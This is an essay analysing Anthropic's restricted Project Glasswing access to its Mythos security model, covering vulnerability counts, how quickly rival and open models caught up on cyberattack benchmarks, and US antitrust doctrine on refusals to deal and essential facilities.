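The roughly 50 initial partners found their first 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, by 22 May. Anthropic reported that most partners had found hundreds each, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

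Mozilla's experience is more informative because it allows a comparison with a public model. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, the public model. The two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but those differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

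The overall count is harder to judge, because Anthropic kept most of the details secret until the owners could fix their software. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) found "something fishy about the data" and called the lack of detail a big problem. Anthropic's separate search of open-source software offers a partial check. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% were real flaws but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. If the partners' figure consists of unreviewed ratings of the same quality, about 6,200 of the 10,000 flaws would be serious, which is still a great many for six weeks' work.

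How far this affects competition depends on what a partner sells. A bank that finds flaws in its own systems saves money and suffers fewer break-ins, but customers rarely choose a bank by the number of flaws in its software. One partner bank also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which is useful but hardly changes the banking market. For a security vendor, however, finding flaws and stopping attacks is the product. A vendor with Mythos Preview could search its customers' systems more thoroughly than an equally skilled competitor without it.

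Partners also got practice using the model. They shared working methods with each other and helped write custom instructions for tasks the model repeats often. They also used Anthropic's software that lets the model map a large program, search it and sort the results. An outsider that got the same model in October still had to learn to use it well.

### Who benefited from the fixes?

Many software products contain the same open-source components, so a fix to one component also protects companies outside the access program. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. wolfSSL's users can now install the patch whether or not Anthropic gave them access to the model.

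But few such fixes were ready by the time the partners had found the 10,000 flaws. Anthropic had used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its public dashboard recorded how many findings led to a patch. Coopersmith (2026) shared the totals with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The table combines these totals with Anthropic's figures for serious flaws.

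| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. This was partly because it was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. People also have to confirm each flaw and write the fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious one. Some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving the model to more companies in April would therefore not have sped up these repairs much, unless the companies had also lent people to do them.

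The security company VulnCheck later found 421 patched flaws on the same dashboard, more than four times the May figure. But Anthropic had still reported less than 10% of its findings to maintainers, and 18 of the flaws it had made public had been fixed before it reported them.

These repairs help an excluded company as a user of software much more than as a competitor. The wolfSSL patch makes a small testing firm and its clients safer, but it doesn't help the firm find flaws in code the clients wrote themselves, which is what they pay the firm to do.

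Outsiders also had a decent substitute for the restricted model when securing their own code. Companies used Anthropic's Claude Security, which ran on the public model Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic also offered the search software from Glasswing to qualifying customers on request, and Cisco published a specification for building a similar system.

### How long did the lead last?

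OpenAI had a model in roughly the same class within weeks. The best early comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for both labs' models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, also from April, did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference of that size could be luck. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

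AISI found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on separate tasks that each test a single skill. Six of these tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours each. Mythos Preview solved all six every time under a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

By August, several public models had caught up with Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation. The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, as good as Mythos Preview in the spring. However, the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which would have blocked much of the same work for an ordinary customer. An excluded firm could therefore not necessarily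 do as much with these models as the testers did. Firms that passed OpenAI's checks could avoid some of the blocks.

Booz Allen, a US consultancy that does a lot of defence work, found a much longer lead in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an index of how well models carry out cyberattacks on their own. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, gave the original scores of the top models among the 18 ranked: 80 for Mythos, 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Mythos completed a whole attack without human help. Booz Allen expected most of the others to reach its level within six months, and has since added newer models and revised the ranking.

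The gap between 80 and 46 in Booz Allen's test seems to conflict with OpenAI's report in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Both can be right, because Booz Allen tested whole attacks, and writing an exploit for a known flaw is only one step in an attack. The lead was probably brief for narrow tasks and lasted at least four months for long, unsupervised ones.

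Booz Allen also found that the software around a model can make up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet scored only 13 alone, but performed about as well as Mythos with an attack harness, a program that supplies hacking tools and keeps the model on task. An excluded firm with good engineers could therefore have closed much of the gap using a public model, though this would have been harder for a small firm without such engineers.

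The wait for Mythos itself was about six months. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, but most outsiders could not apply to use a Mythos model directly under published rules until 6 October. Anthropic now promises to add new models to all three access tiers. This matters more than the price because an approved newcomer should get the next model when the original partners do, although with more blocked requests.

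### Open models and falling prices

An excluded firm can also download an open-weight model and run it itself, and no lab can deny the firm access or cut it off later. The lead that selective access gives can therefore last only until open-weight models catch up with the restricted one.

That time has been fairly short. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, matched closed models from February on single skills and models from November 2025 on simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, found an average lag of four months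 across all subjects since January 2026.

If open models lag by six or seven months, one would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026. But AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat April's unusually large jump. The results of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, gave reason to doubt that they would. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It also never gained full control of the target program on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test that OpenAI had also used, while the best models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

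Open models can be much cheaper for tasks they can handle. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28. A small security firm could use the cheaper model to search every client's code for ordinary flaws. However often it ran the search, though, the firm might still miss the subtle flaws that Mythos was valuable for finding.

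List prices can also exaggerate the savings. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Kimi K3 costs 70% less per token, but it uses a lot of tokens per answer. Running the same set of general tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $5,631 with Fable 5, a saving of 57%. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast as Fable 5.

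### What could outlast the lead

Even when everyone can get a good model, established companies keep their customers, sales staff and data. Taboga argues that these assets protect them when AI models become cheaper and more alike. When Kimi K3 came out, shares in the Chinese AI companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, lost only 0.7% and 1.3%. The pattern fits this argument, but Taboga does not attribute the falls to the release alone because other news moved markets on the same days.

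CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had assets of this kind long before Glasswing, which makes entrenchment harder to prove. If they are still ahead in 2027, early access may have helped, or their existing strength may have been enough.

A six-month lead could still have lasting effects through contracts. Suppose a hospital picked a Glasswing partner over a smaller company as its security vendor in June 2026 because the partner had Mythos. If the hospital signed for three years, the smaller company could not compete for its business again until 2029, even if it got the same model in October. A hospital choosing in November could compare the two on more equal terms. The harm therefore depends on how many customers signed long contracts during those six months and how many of them cared about the model.

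At least three of Glasswing's eleven named partners have also invested in Anthropic. Taboga lists Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, among Anthropic's investors, and Besanson adds Microsoft, with an investment of up to $5 billion. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in OpenAI too.

Investments like these give Anthropic a reason to please its investors. But an investor also benefits when Anthropic earns more, so it has something to gain if Anthropic sells Mythos to the investor's competitors. The investments are weak evidence of favouritism, as are the same three companies' cloud deals with Anthropic. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had turned away a company that had equally important software and had not invested, but Anthropic's refusals are not public.

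Anthropic's figures count the flaws partners found, and AISI's tests measure what the models can do, but neither tracks the sales of the companies left out. Besanson suggests giving partners and outsiders the same benchmark to see whether their scores fall into two separate groups. That would measure the difference in capability, but not whether customers noticed the difference or cared about it.

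A better test would follow contract wins, renewals and prices at security vendors that got early access and at similar vendors that did not. It would have to compare each group's growth before and after April, because many of the partners were already larger. A second comparison is possible because Anthropic admitted some of the excluded vendors in October. If lack of access was holding the excluded vendors back, the newly admitted ones should have started to recover, while those still waiting should not have.

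## When does US law oblige a company to supply a rival?

US law almost never obliges a company to supply a rival. The main exception applies when a monopolist gives up profit by ending an arrangement with a competitor in order to weaken that competitor. A firm that a lab never admitted to its program can hardly use this exception. A customer that a lab cuts off has a better argument but would probably still lose, mainly because no lab has a clear and lasting monopoly.

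### The right to choose customers

In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the government prosecuted a soap maker for refusing to sell to dealers who charged less than its suggested prices. The Supreme Court sided with Colgate, holding that a manufacturer with no purpose to create or maintain a monopoly may decide whom to sell to and may announce in advance when it will refuse. A lab that publishes admission criteria and turns down applicants who fail them is using both rights.

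The condition about monopoly allowed an exception, which the Court applied in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing (Ski Co.) owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and its rival Highlands owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four and split the revenue according to how many people skied at each. Ski Co. then demanded that Highlands accept a fixed 12.5% of the revenue, less than it had been earning. Highlands refused, and Ski Co. ended the joint ticket.

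Slawson recounts in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* how Highlands tried to put together a replacement. It offered to buy Ski Co.'s lift tickets at full retail price and bundle them with its own, but Ski Co. would not sell. Highlands then gave its customers vouchers that Ski Co. could have exchanged for full cash value, but Ski Co. would not accept them. Most visitors wanted to ski several mountains, so they bought Ski Co.'s three-area ticket. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.

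The Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million to Highlands. A company that turns away customers paying full price loses money, so it presumably expects to gain in some other way. Ski Co. had no convincing explanation, such as lower costs or better service for skiers. The jury could therefore conclude that it was giving up short-run sales to weaken a smaller competitor in the long run. Lawyers call this a profit sacrifice, and most later disputes have been about how to prove one.

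### How the Supreme Court narrowed the exception

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a telecommunications statute required Verizon to share its New York phone network with competitors. A law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of those competitors, sued because Verizon had handled competitors' orders badly. The Court found no antitrust violation. Verizon had never dealt with these competitors voluntarily and did not otherwise sell the services they wanted, so its reluctance was poor evidence that it was sacrificing profit. The Court also placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of what section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids.

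It gave three reasons for caution. Companies may invest less in something valuable if they have to share it, and their competitors may not build their own if they can demand access. A court that orders a company to supply a rival must also set the price and other terms, which judges are badly placed to do. Competitors that have to negotiate with each other also get more opportunities to collude.

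Five years later, in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Court applied this rule to a complaint about prices. Small internet providers rented phone lines from AT&T and also competed with it for customers. They complained that AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little, that they could not make a profit. The Court reasoned that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply them at all, it had no duty to do so on terms that left them a profit. AT&T's low retail prices would be illegal only if they were predatory, which means they would at least have to be below cost. A security vendor therefore cannot win just by showing that a lab charges a lot for its model and very little for its own code scanner.

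### Strict and open readings

The strictest test comes from *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court. Microsoft had shown outside developers how to use certain features of Windows 95 before its release, then withdrew its support for those features. Novell said this delayed its word processor, WordPerfect. The court required Novell to show that the earlier dealings were voluntary and presumably profitable, and that the withdrawal made no economic sense except as a way to harm competition. Novell could not show the second. The court looked at Microsoft's profits as a whole, and the company could earn more from its own office software even if it earned less from Windows.

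In *FTC v. Facebook* (2021), a federal judge added another condition, that the company must already sell the product to similar customers. According to Slawson, the judge also required that harming competition be the "only conceivable rationale" for giving up the profit from a sale. Under that test, almost any believable business reason would defeat the claim.

Oddly, under the profit-sacrifice test, a supplier that competes with its customer is legally safer when it takes more business from that customer. The lab in the earlier example loses $400 in model fees when a vendor loses 100 customers, and earns $10 for each of them that switches to the lab's own scanner. If 60 switch, the lab is immediately $200 better off, so under *Novell* it has sacrificed nothing. If only 25 switch, the lab is $150 worse off, and the vendor may have a case.

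*The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) makes the same criticism in general terms, arguing that the refusals most likely to shut out rivals are the least likely to meet the courts' requirements. The defence of the strict test is that every company prefers its own sales to a competitor's, so courts need a way to tell that ordinary preference from an attempt to monopolise.

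Other appeals courts have been more open to such claims. In *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), Comcast controlled the clearinghouses through which cable companies sell regional television advertising. For years it let Viamedia use them on behalf of smaller cable companies. It then cut off access, which those companies could regain only by hiring Comcast instead. Viamedia alleged that Comcast gave up advertising revenue during the dispute. Comcast offered a business reason for its refusal, but the Seventh Circuit let the claim proceed, reasoning that a court should weigh such reasons later, with evidence.

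*Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023) gave plaintiffs a way to avoid the strict test. Johns Manville, the dominant maker of a type of pipe insulation, allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from Chase, a new competitor. The Tenth Circuit revived the case, treating the threats as a way to force distributors to deal only with Johns Manville rather than as a refusal to supply a rival.

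In *Duke Energy v. NTE* (2024), NTE had built an efficient power plant and was trying to win a large customer from Duke, a utility in the Carolinas. Duke allegedly offered that customer a discount and ended an agreement to connect NTE's next plant to the grid. The Fourth Circuit ruled that a court must judge such conduct as a whole and may not dismiss the case just because each part looks lawful on its own.

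None of these three rulings found the defendant liable, but each allowed a case to continue that a stricter court might have ended. A vendor's chances against a lab therefore depend partly on where the vendor sues.

### When losing supply is not enough

A plaintiff can lose its only supplier and still have no case, as three small food companies found in *OWN Your Hunger v. Rahal*. They made low-calorie spreads, sauces and chocolate with EPG, a fat substitute with 0.7 calories per gram, compared with about 9 for ordinary fat. Only Epogee made EPG, and it held patents on the process. In May 2025 David Protein, which uses EPG in its protein bars, bought Epogee for $75 million and told the three companies it would take no more orders from them. Peter Rahal, one of David's founders, said David would be "taking all the supply".

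Judge Marrero dismissed the case in February (*Decision and Order*, 2026). He was willing to assume that EPG was its own market, but that market had one seller both before and after the purchase, and the companies did not allege that EPG production had fallen. They described harm in the markets for food, which they had defined in several conflicting ways. They never explained why shoppers would treat a low-calorie sauce as a substitute for a protein bar, or why bars without EPG did not compete with David's. Marrero therefore did not need to decide whether the refusal met the *Aspen Skiing* standard.

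In March the court let the companies try again (Perlman 2026, *Food Cos. Get Another Shot At David Protein Antitrust Case*). By early November it had dismissed the case for good, again because it found no harm in any specific market (Law360, *David Protein Escapes Ingredient Antitrust Suit For Good*).

A security vendor suing a lab would face the same task. For example, it might propose a market for testing power companies' systems. It would then have to show that power companies do not consider testers who use public models a good substitute, and that the companies now pay more or get worse tests.

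The vendor would have a stronger case than the food companies in one respect. David used the EPG itself, so total output did not fall. A lab with spare computing capacity can supply one more customer without taking the model from anyone else, so refusing a paying vendor probably reduces output.

A lawsuit can also take too long to restore access. The food companies sued in June 2025 and had not got past the first stage of the case after 17 months. Most outsiders waited about six months for direct access to a Mythos model, so a similar case over Project Glasswing would have outlasted the exclusion. A plaintiff can ask for an emergency order, but the court rejected the food companies' request within about two weeks because they seemed unlikely to win. A vendor could still seek damages after it got access, and US courts triple antitrust damages, as they did for Highlands.

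### A firm that was never admitted

Suppose a lab rejected a small penetration-testing firm's application for a withheld model. To win under section 2, the firm would first have to show that the lab has monopoly power. Courts usually look for a market share well above half and power that lasts. Even in a narrowly defined market, Anthropic's lead in the spring of 2026 probably would not qualify, because it lasted only a few months.

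The firm also has to be the lab's competitor, or close to it. Anthropic does not sell penetration tests by human experts, so it would not gain a monopoly over them if the firm closed. A partner such as CrowdStrike might benefit from the closure, but CrowdStrike did not refuse to supply anyone. A company that sells automated code scanning would have a stronger case, because it competes with Anthropic's Claude Security.

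The lack of earlier dealings is an even clearer problem. The firm may have bought Anthropic's public models for years, but Anthropic still sells it those models and has never sold it Mythos. Slawson notes that the judge in the Facebook case considered a policy of refusing access "plainly lawful" towards rivals with which Facebook had no previous dealings. The firm could meet the condition about similar customers, since Anthropic supplies other security companies, but that would not be enough by itself.

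Anthropic gave up revenue by turning customers away. But at first it kept Mythos Preview from nearly all of its business customers, most of which do not compete with it in any market. That is hard to explain as a plan to weaken a few rivals, and fits much better with Anthropic's stated fear that criminals would misuse the model.

### A customer whose supply is ended

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the supply of its Claude models to Windsurf, a company that makes an AI coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, a deal that later collapsed. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that these reports were the main reason for the cut, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He also mentioned a shortage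 of computing capacity.

Unlike the small testing firm, Windsurf had a record of dealing with the lab. It also had some evidence that Anthropic sacrificed profit. *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reported that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity and that Anthropic refused. Windsurf's willingness to pay resembles Highlands' offer to pay full price for lift tickets.

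But if Anthropic was short of capacity, it could sell the same computing time to someone else and lose nothing. Slawson considers a comparable case, in which a cloud company takes scarce computing power away from competitors and uses it to greatly improve its own AI. A court would easily find that lawful.

Windsurf could also point out that Anthropic treated similar customers better. According to The American Bazaar, the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 from the day it was released, while Windsurf did not. Copilot belongs to Microsoft, which was a major investor in OpenAI. But investing in a competitor is different from being owned by one, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to worry about what OpenAI could learn as Windsurf's owner.

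The claim would most likely fail for lack of monopoly power. OpenAI and Google sold competing coding models, and Windsurf quickly found other companies that could supply the older Claude models. Without a monopoly, Anthropic was free to refuse to supply a customer on the grounds that a rival was about to own it.

OpenAI announced a similar cut-off in 2026 but never carried it out. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI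 are now both part of SpaceX.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds protections around how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs.

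OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, so earlier dealings would have been easy to prove. But the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. Cursor had accepted that risk, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor also had other suppliers, and was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

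The two sides would have argued most about motive. OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the move strengthened Codex and turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". IDC may well be right, but the strict test requires more than a competitive advantage. OpenAI had a believable business reason, and the December agreement supports it because the company resumed full supply once it had the protections it said it needed.

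OpenAI and Anthropic also did not go as far as Ski Co., which would not sell Highlands a ticket even at full price. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices, and Windsurf's users could reach Claude Sonnet 4 with their own Anthropic accounts. This was less convenient than using a built-in model.

### A partner moved to a lower tier

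Moving a company to a lower access tier is harder to classify than cutting it off. Suppose a security vendor has Specialized Access to Mythos, and Anthropic moves the vendor down to Defense Access. The vendor can still use the model, but the safeguards now block requests it needs for part of its work, such as writing exploits.

The vendor can show earlier dealings, but the lab would argue that it still supplies the model and that the dispute is only about terms, as in *linkLine*. That argument is sound if the lab never had a duty to deal, but if the earlier dealings created one, a court could treat very bad terms as a refusal to supply. The terms here might be that bad, because a scanner that can no longer confirm whether a flaw is exploitable may be worth little to the vendor's customers.

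The lab's loss would be small and hard to measure, because it would lose the fees for the blocked requests but save some of the cost of supervising a high-risk account. If it acted after seeing signs of misuse, it would also have a good business reason for the demotion. The vendor's case would be much stronger if the vendor had a clean record, similar vendors kept their tier, and the demotion came just before the lab launched a competing product. Under *Duke Energy*, the vendor could present the demotion together with the lab's other conduct, such as a long delay in approving the vendor's product.

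*Chase Manufacturing* would help a vendor that lost its tier because it also bought models from another lab. The lab would be using access to keep its customers away from a competitor, so the vendor could avoid the strict test for refusals. The vendor would still have to show that the lab was powerful enough for this to harm competition. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have demoted a vendor for this reason.

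A demoted vendor may struggle to find out why it was demoted. It usually can't demand the lab's internal documents until it has filed a complaint with enough facts to make its claim plausible. Anthropic publishes no rule requiring it to explain a demotion. The less a lab explains, the harder it is for the vendor to get the documents that would show the lab's motive.

### Should the duty be broader?

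Hovenkamp argues that courts have made the exception too narrow because they treat two kinds of refusal alike. In what Hovenkamp calls a primary refusal, a company protects its original business. For example, a company that owns the only satellites providing fast internet in rural areas might refuse to let competing internet providers use them. In a secondary refusal, the company harms competition in a neighbouring market, for example by blocking other companies' internet phone services so that customers have to use its own.

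A duty to share the satellites with other internet providers could discourage companies from building them. Hovenkamp would therefore allow primary refusals unless another law, such as a regulation, requires sharing. A duty to carry other phone services is different, because the company keeps its internet monopoly and the profits from it. Hovenkamp would judge secondary refusals much like tying, in which a seller makes customers of one product take another as well. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal shut rivals out of an appreciable part of the neighbouring market, but not that the company sacrificed profit.

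A lab would be making a primary refusal if it refused to supply a company that wanted to resell its model as a competing chatbot, and a secondary one if it sold its own code scanner but refused to supply rival scanner vendors. Hovenkamp's rule would remove the odd result of the $200 gain, because whether the lab profited immediately from cutting off the vendor would no longer matter. The effect on investment would be smaller than in a primary case but not zero, because labs also use profits from their own products to pay for training.

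Many economists oppose a duty to deal. In *Antitrust Antidote*, Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues cite Dennis Carlton's argument that a court ordering supply would have to set the price, which it has no special expertise in doing. Carlton also argues that if supplying a rival were efficient, the two companies would have their own reasons to agree. Wong-Ervin and colleagues add that companies may avoid working together if they cannot stop later, and may innovate less if they have to share the results on terms they would not have chosen. They are also troubled that the Ninth Circuit seemed to accept essential facilities as a separate exception in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2026).

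The warning about working together is the most relevant to limited-access programs. Courts are more willing to punish a monopolist for ending supply than for never starting it, so a cautious lab could exclude competing vendors from the start. Those vendors would be worse off than if they had been given a trial period. Carlton's point about private incentives is weaker here, because labs mostly charge every buyer the same price per token.

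A court would have to supervise the price of AI models, even though labs' published price lists make setting one look easier than it is for satellites. If the court only ordered a lab to apply the same list to everyone, the lab could raise the list price. Rival scanner vendors would then pay more, while the lab's payments for its own scanner would only move money from one part of the company to another. The court would also have to decide which vendors are safe to supply, and judges have even less experience with that than with supervising prices.

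Hovenkamp's rule would do little for most of the firms that labs turned away in 2026. A plaintiff would still have to show that the lab had a monopoly in the original market, which Windsurf and Cursor could not have done. The small testing firm would gain nothing, because the lab does not sell a competing service. The rule would matter much more if one lab kept a several-year lead and used it to take over the market for security software.

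## Is a withheld model an essential facility?

A US court would probably not treat a withheld model as an essential facility, because other labs have usually offered something comparable within months. The essential-facilities doctrine can force a monopolist to share something that competitors need and cannot reproduce. Unlike the profit-sacrifice exception, it does not require the two firms to have dealt with each other before, so it may appeal to a firm that never had access to the model. European law also sets strict conditions but relaxes them for products that a company made for outsiders to use. A lab that already supplies partners may fall under those looser rules, though only if it is dominant.

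### Bridges, power lines and telephones

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railroads agreed to buy up the companies that moved trains through St. Louis. The city lies on the Mississippi, so railroads needed a bridge or a ferry to connect with the lines on the other side. The group's Terminal Railroad Association began with the main station and the only railroad bridge. A competing bridge opened in 1890. Congress had barred owners of other bridges from holding its shares but later dropped the ban, and the Association took control of the bridge. When the Rock Island railroad tried to secure its own route into the city by buying the ferry company, the Association bid against it. Rock Island eventually joined the owners and handed over its ferry shares.

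In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a group of railroads' joint control of the city's terminals was an illegal restraint of trade. The Court ordered the owners to rewrite their contracts so that other railroads could use the terminals on equal terms, and threatened to break up the system if they failed. It did not break up the system immediately because a single terminal had advantages for the public. The owners' agreement had already provided for equal terms, but outsiders had no way to enforce them. The Court stressed that its conclusion rested largely on the unusual geography of St. Louis.

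*Otter Tail Power v. United States* (1973) involved a single company that sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts with several towns ran out, the towns wanted to set up their own electricity services. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. A town could build its own local wires but not a line to a distant power plant. The Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had violated section 2 of the Sherman Act.

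The doctrine got its name only in 1977, when a federal appeals court in Washington used the term in a dispute over a football stadium. The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) then set out the version that US courts still use. MCI was building long-distance phone lines between cities and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections. To win such a case, a plaintiff must prove four elements:

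1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI won on the local connections but lost on a claim about AT&T's long-distance lines. It wanted to connect those lines to its own so that it could serve cities its network did not reach. The court found too little evidence that the long-distance lines were essential. A plaintiff that needs one part of a monopolist's network therefore has no automatic right to the rest.

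### Objections to the doctrine

The antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda attacked the doctrine in 1989. A law review article, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, quotes his objection to its starting assumption that all business assets are open to sharing: "Do we really want to assume that everything we have is up for grabs?" The article adds that the four-part test is circular, because a facility counts as essential if it meets four elements, the first of which already assumes that it is essential. Areeda wanted courts to order sharing only if it would probably lower prices or increase output or innovation, and never if they could not supervise the result.

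Many lawyers believed that the Supreme Court had endorsed the essential facilities doctrine, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*. But in *Trinko* (2004), the Court wrote that it had never recognised the doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it". Some appeals courts therefore still apply it, while others have never adopted it.

Scholars disagree about whether the essential facilities doctrine deserves a revival. In Competition Policy International's essay collection *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023), Thomas Nachbar argues that the doctrine distracts courts from asking whether the company did anything anticompetitive. He would treat sharing as a possible remedy for some other wrong. This fits the St. Louis railroad case well, since the railroads did wrong by buying up every alternative and sharing was the remedy. Anthropic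 trained Mythos itself and did not buy up competing models, so on Nachbar's view there would be nothing to remedy.

Nikolas Guggenberger defends the doctrine in the same collection and argues that many objections to it rest on myths. One is that monopolists have no reason to take over neighbouring markets, and Guggenberger is probably right to call this a myth. In Besanson's model of AI suppliers, for example, a lab has a reason to serve its rivals badly when it earns little from selling them access. But the doctrine requires that rivals be unable to manage without the lab's model, and a motive to exclude them does not show that.

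### Why AliveCor lost to Apple

Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so an excluded firm might well sue there. Appeals would go to the Ninth Circuit, which recognises essential facilities as an exception separate from *Aspen Skiing*. In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, Judge Friedland (2026) explained how the court applies the essential facilities exception.

In 2017 AliveCor released SmartRhythm, a feature for the Apple Watch. It looked for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and told the wearer when to take an electrocardiogram. SmartRhythm relied on heart rates that the watch calculated in its workout mode. A year later Apple switched to an algorithm that was more accurate during exercise, and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data with developers. SmartRhythm no longer worked reliably, and AliveCor withdrew it in 2019. Apple had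 launched its own heart rhythm feature around the time of the switch.

Apple did not dispute that it had monopoly power over heart rhythm apps on its watch, but it won because the old data was not essential. Apple's own feature used a third kind of heart data instead of the old or new algorithm, and Apple shared that data with developers too. AliveCor objected that it could build only a worse product with this third kind. Friedland answered that a monopolist need not provide whatever a competitor believes would let it offer a better product than the monopolist's.

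The ruling weakens the case of firms that want the best model available. A security vendor would have to show that it cannot compete without Mythos, not just that Mythos would improve its product.

### Does the lab control something essential?

*AliveCor* suggests looking at which model the lab's own competing product uses. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, ran on Opus 4.7, a public model that any rival vendor could buy. The scanner did not use Mythos Preview, so that model was not essential for competing with it.

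A rival scanner vendor would have its best claim for the two months from August to October, when Anthropic's own scanning service used Mythos 5 but most outside vendors could not yet apply for access. Even then, Anthropic was working with some security vendors, so it was not keeping the model entirely to itself.

The plaintiff also has to prove a monopoly. According to John Taladay's essay in the Competition Policy International collection, US courts typically look for a market share above 70% and almost never find a monopoly below 50%. Anthropic would have a large enough share only in a market limited to the very strongest models, and a court would ask why the market should be that narrow. Vendors that sell ordinary code scanning may do well with a weaker model that finds most flaws and leaves the rest to human experts.

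In *AliveCor* the market covered only apps on a single brand of watch, and Apple did not contest that definition on appeal. The limit made some sense, because someone who has bought an Apple Watch can't run apps made for another company's watch on it. A hospital choosing a security vendor, however, can hire one that uses OpenAI's models, an open model or no AI at all, so a market limited to products built on Mythos would be hard to defend.

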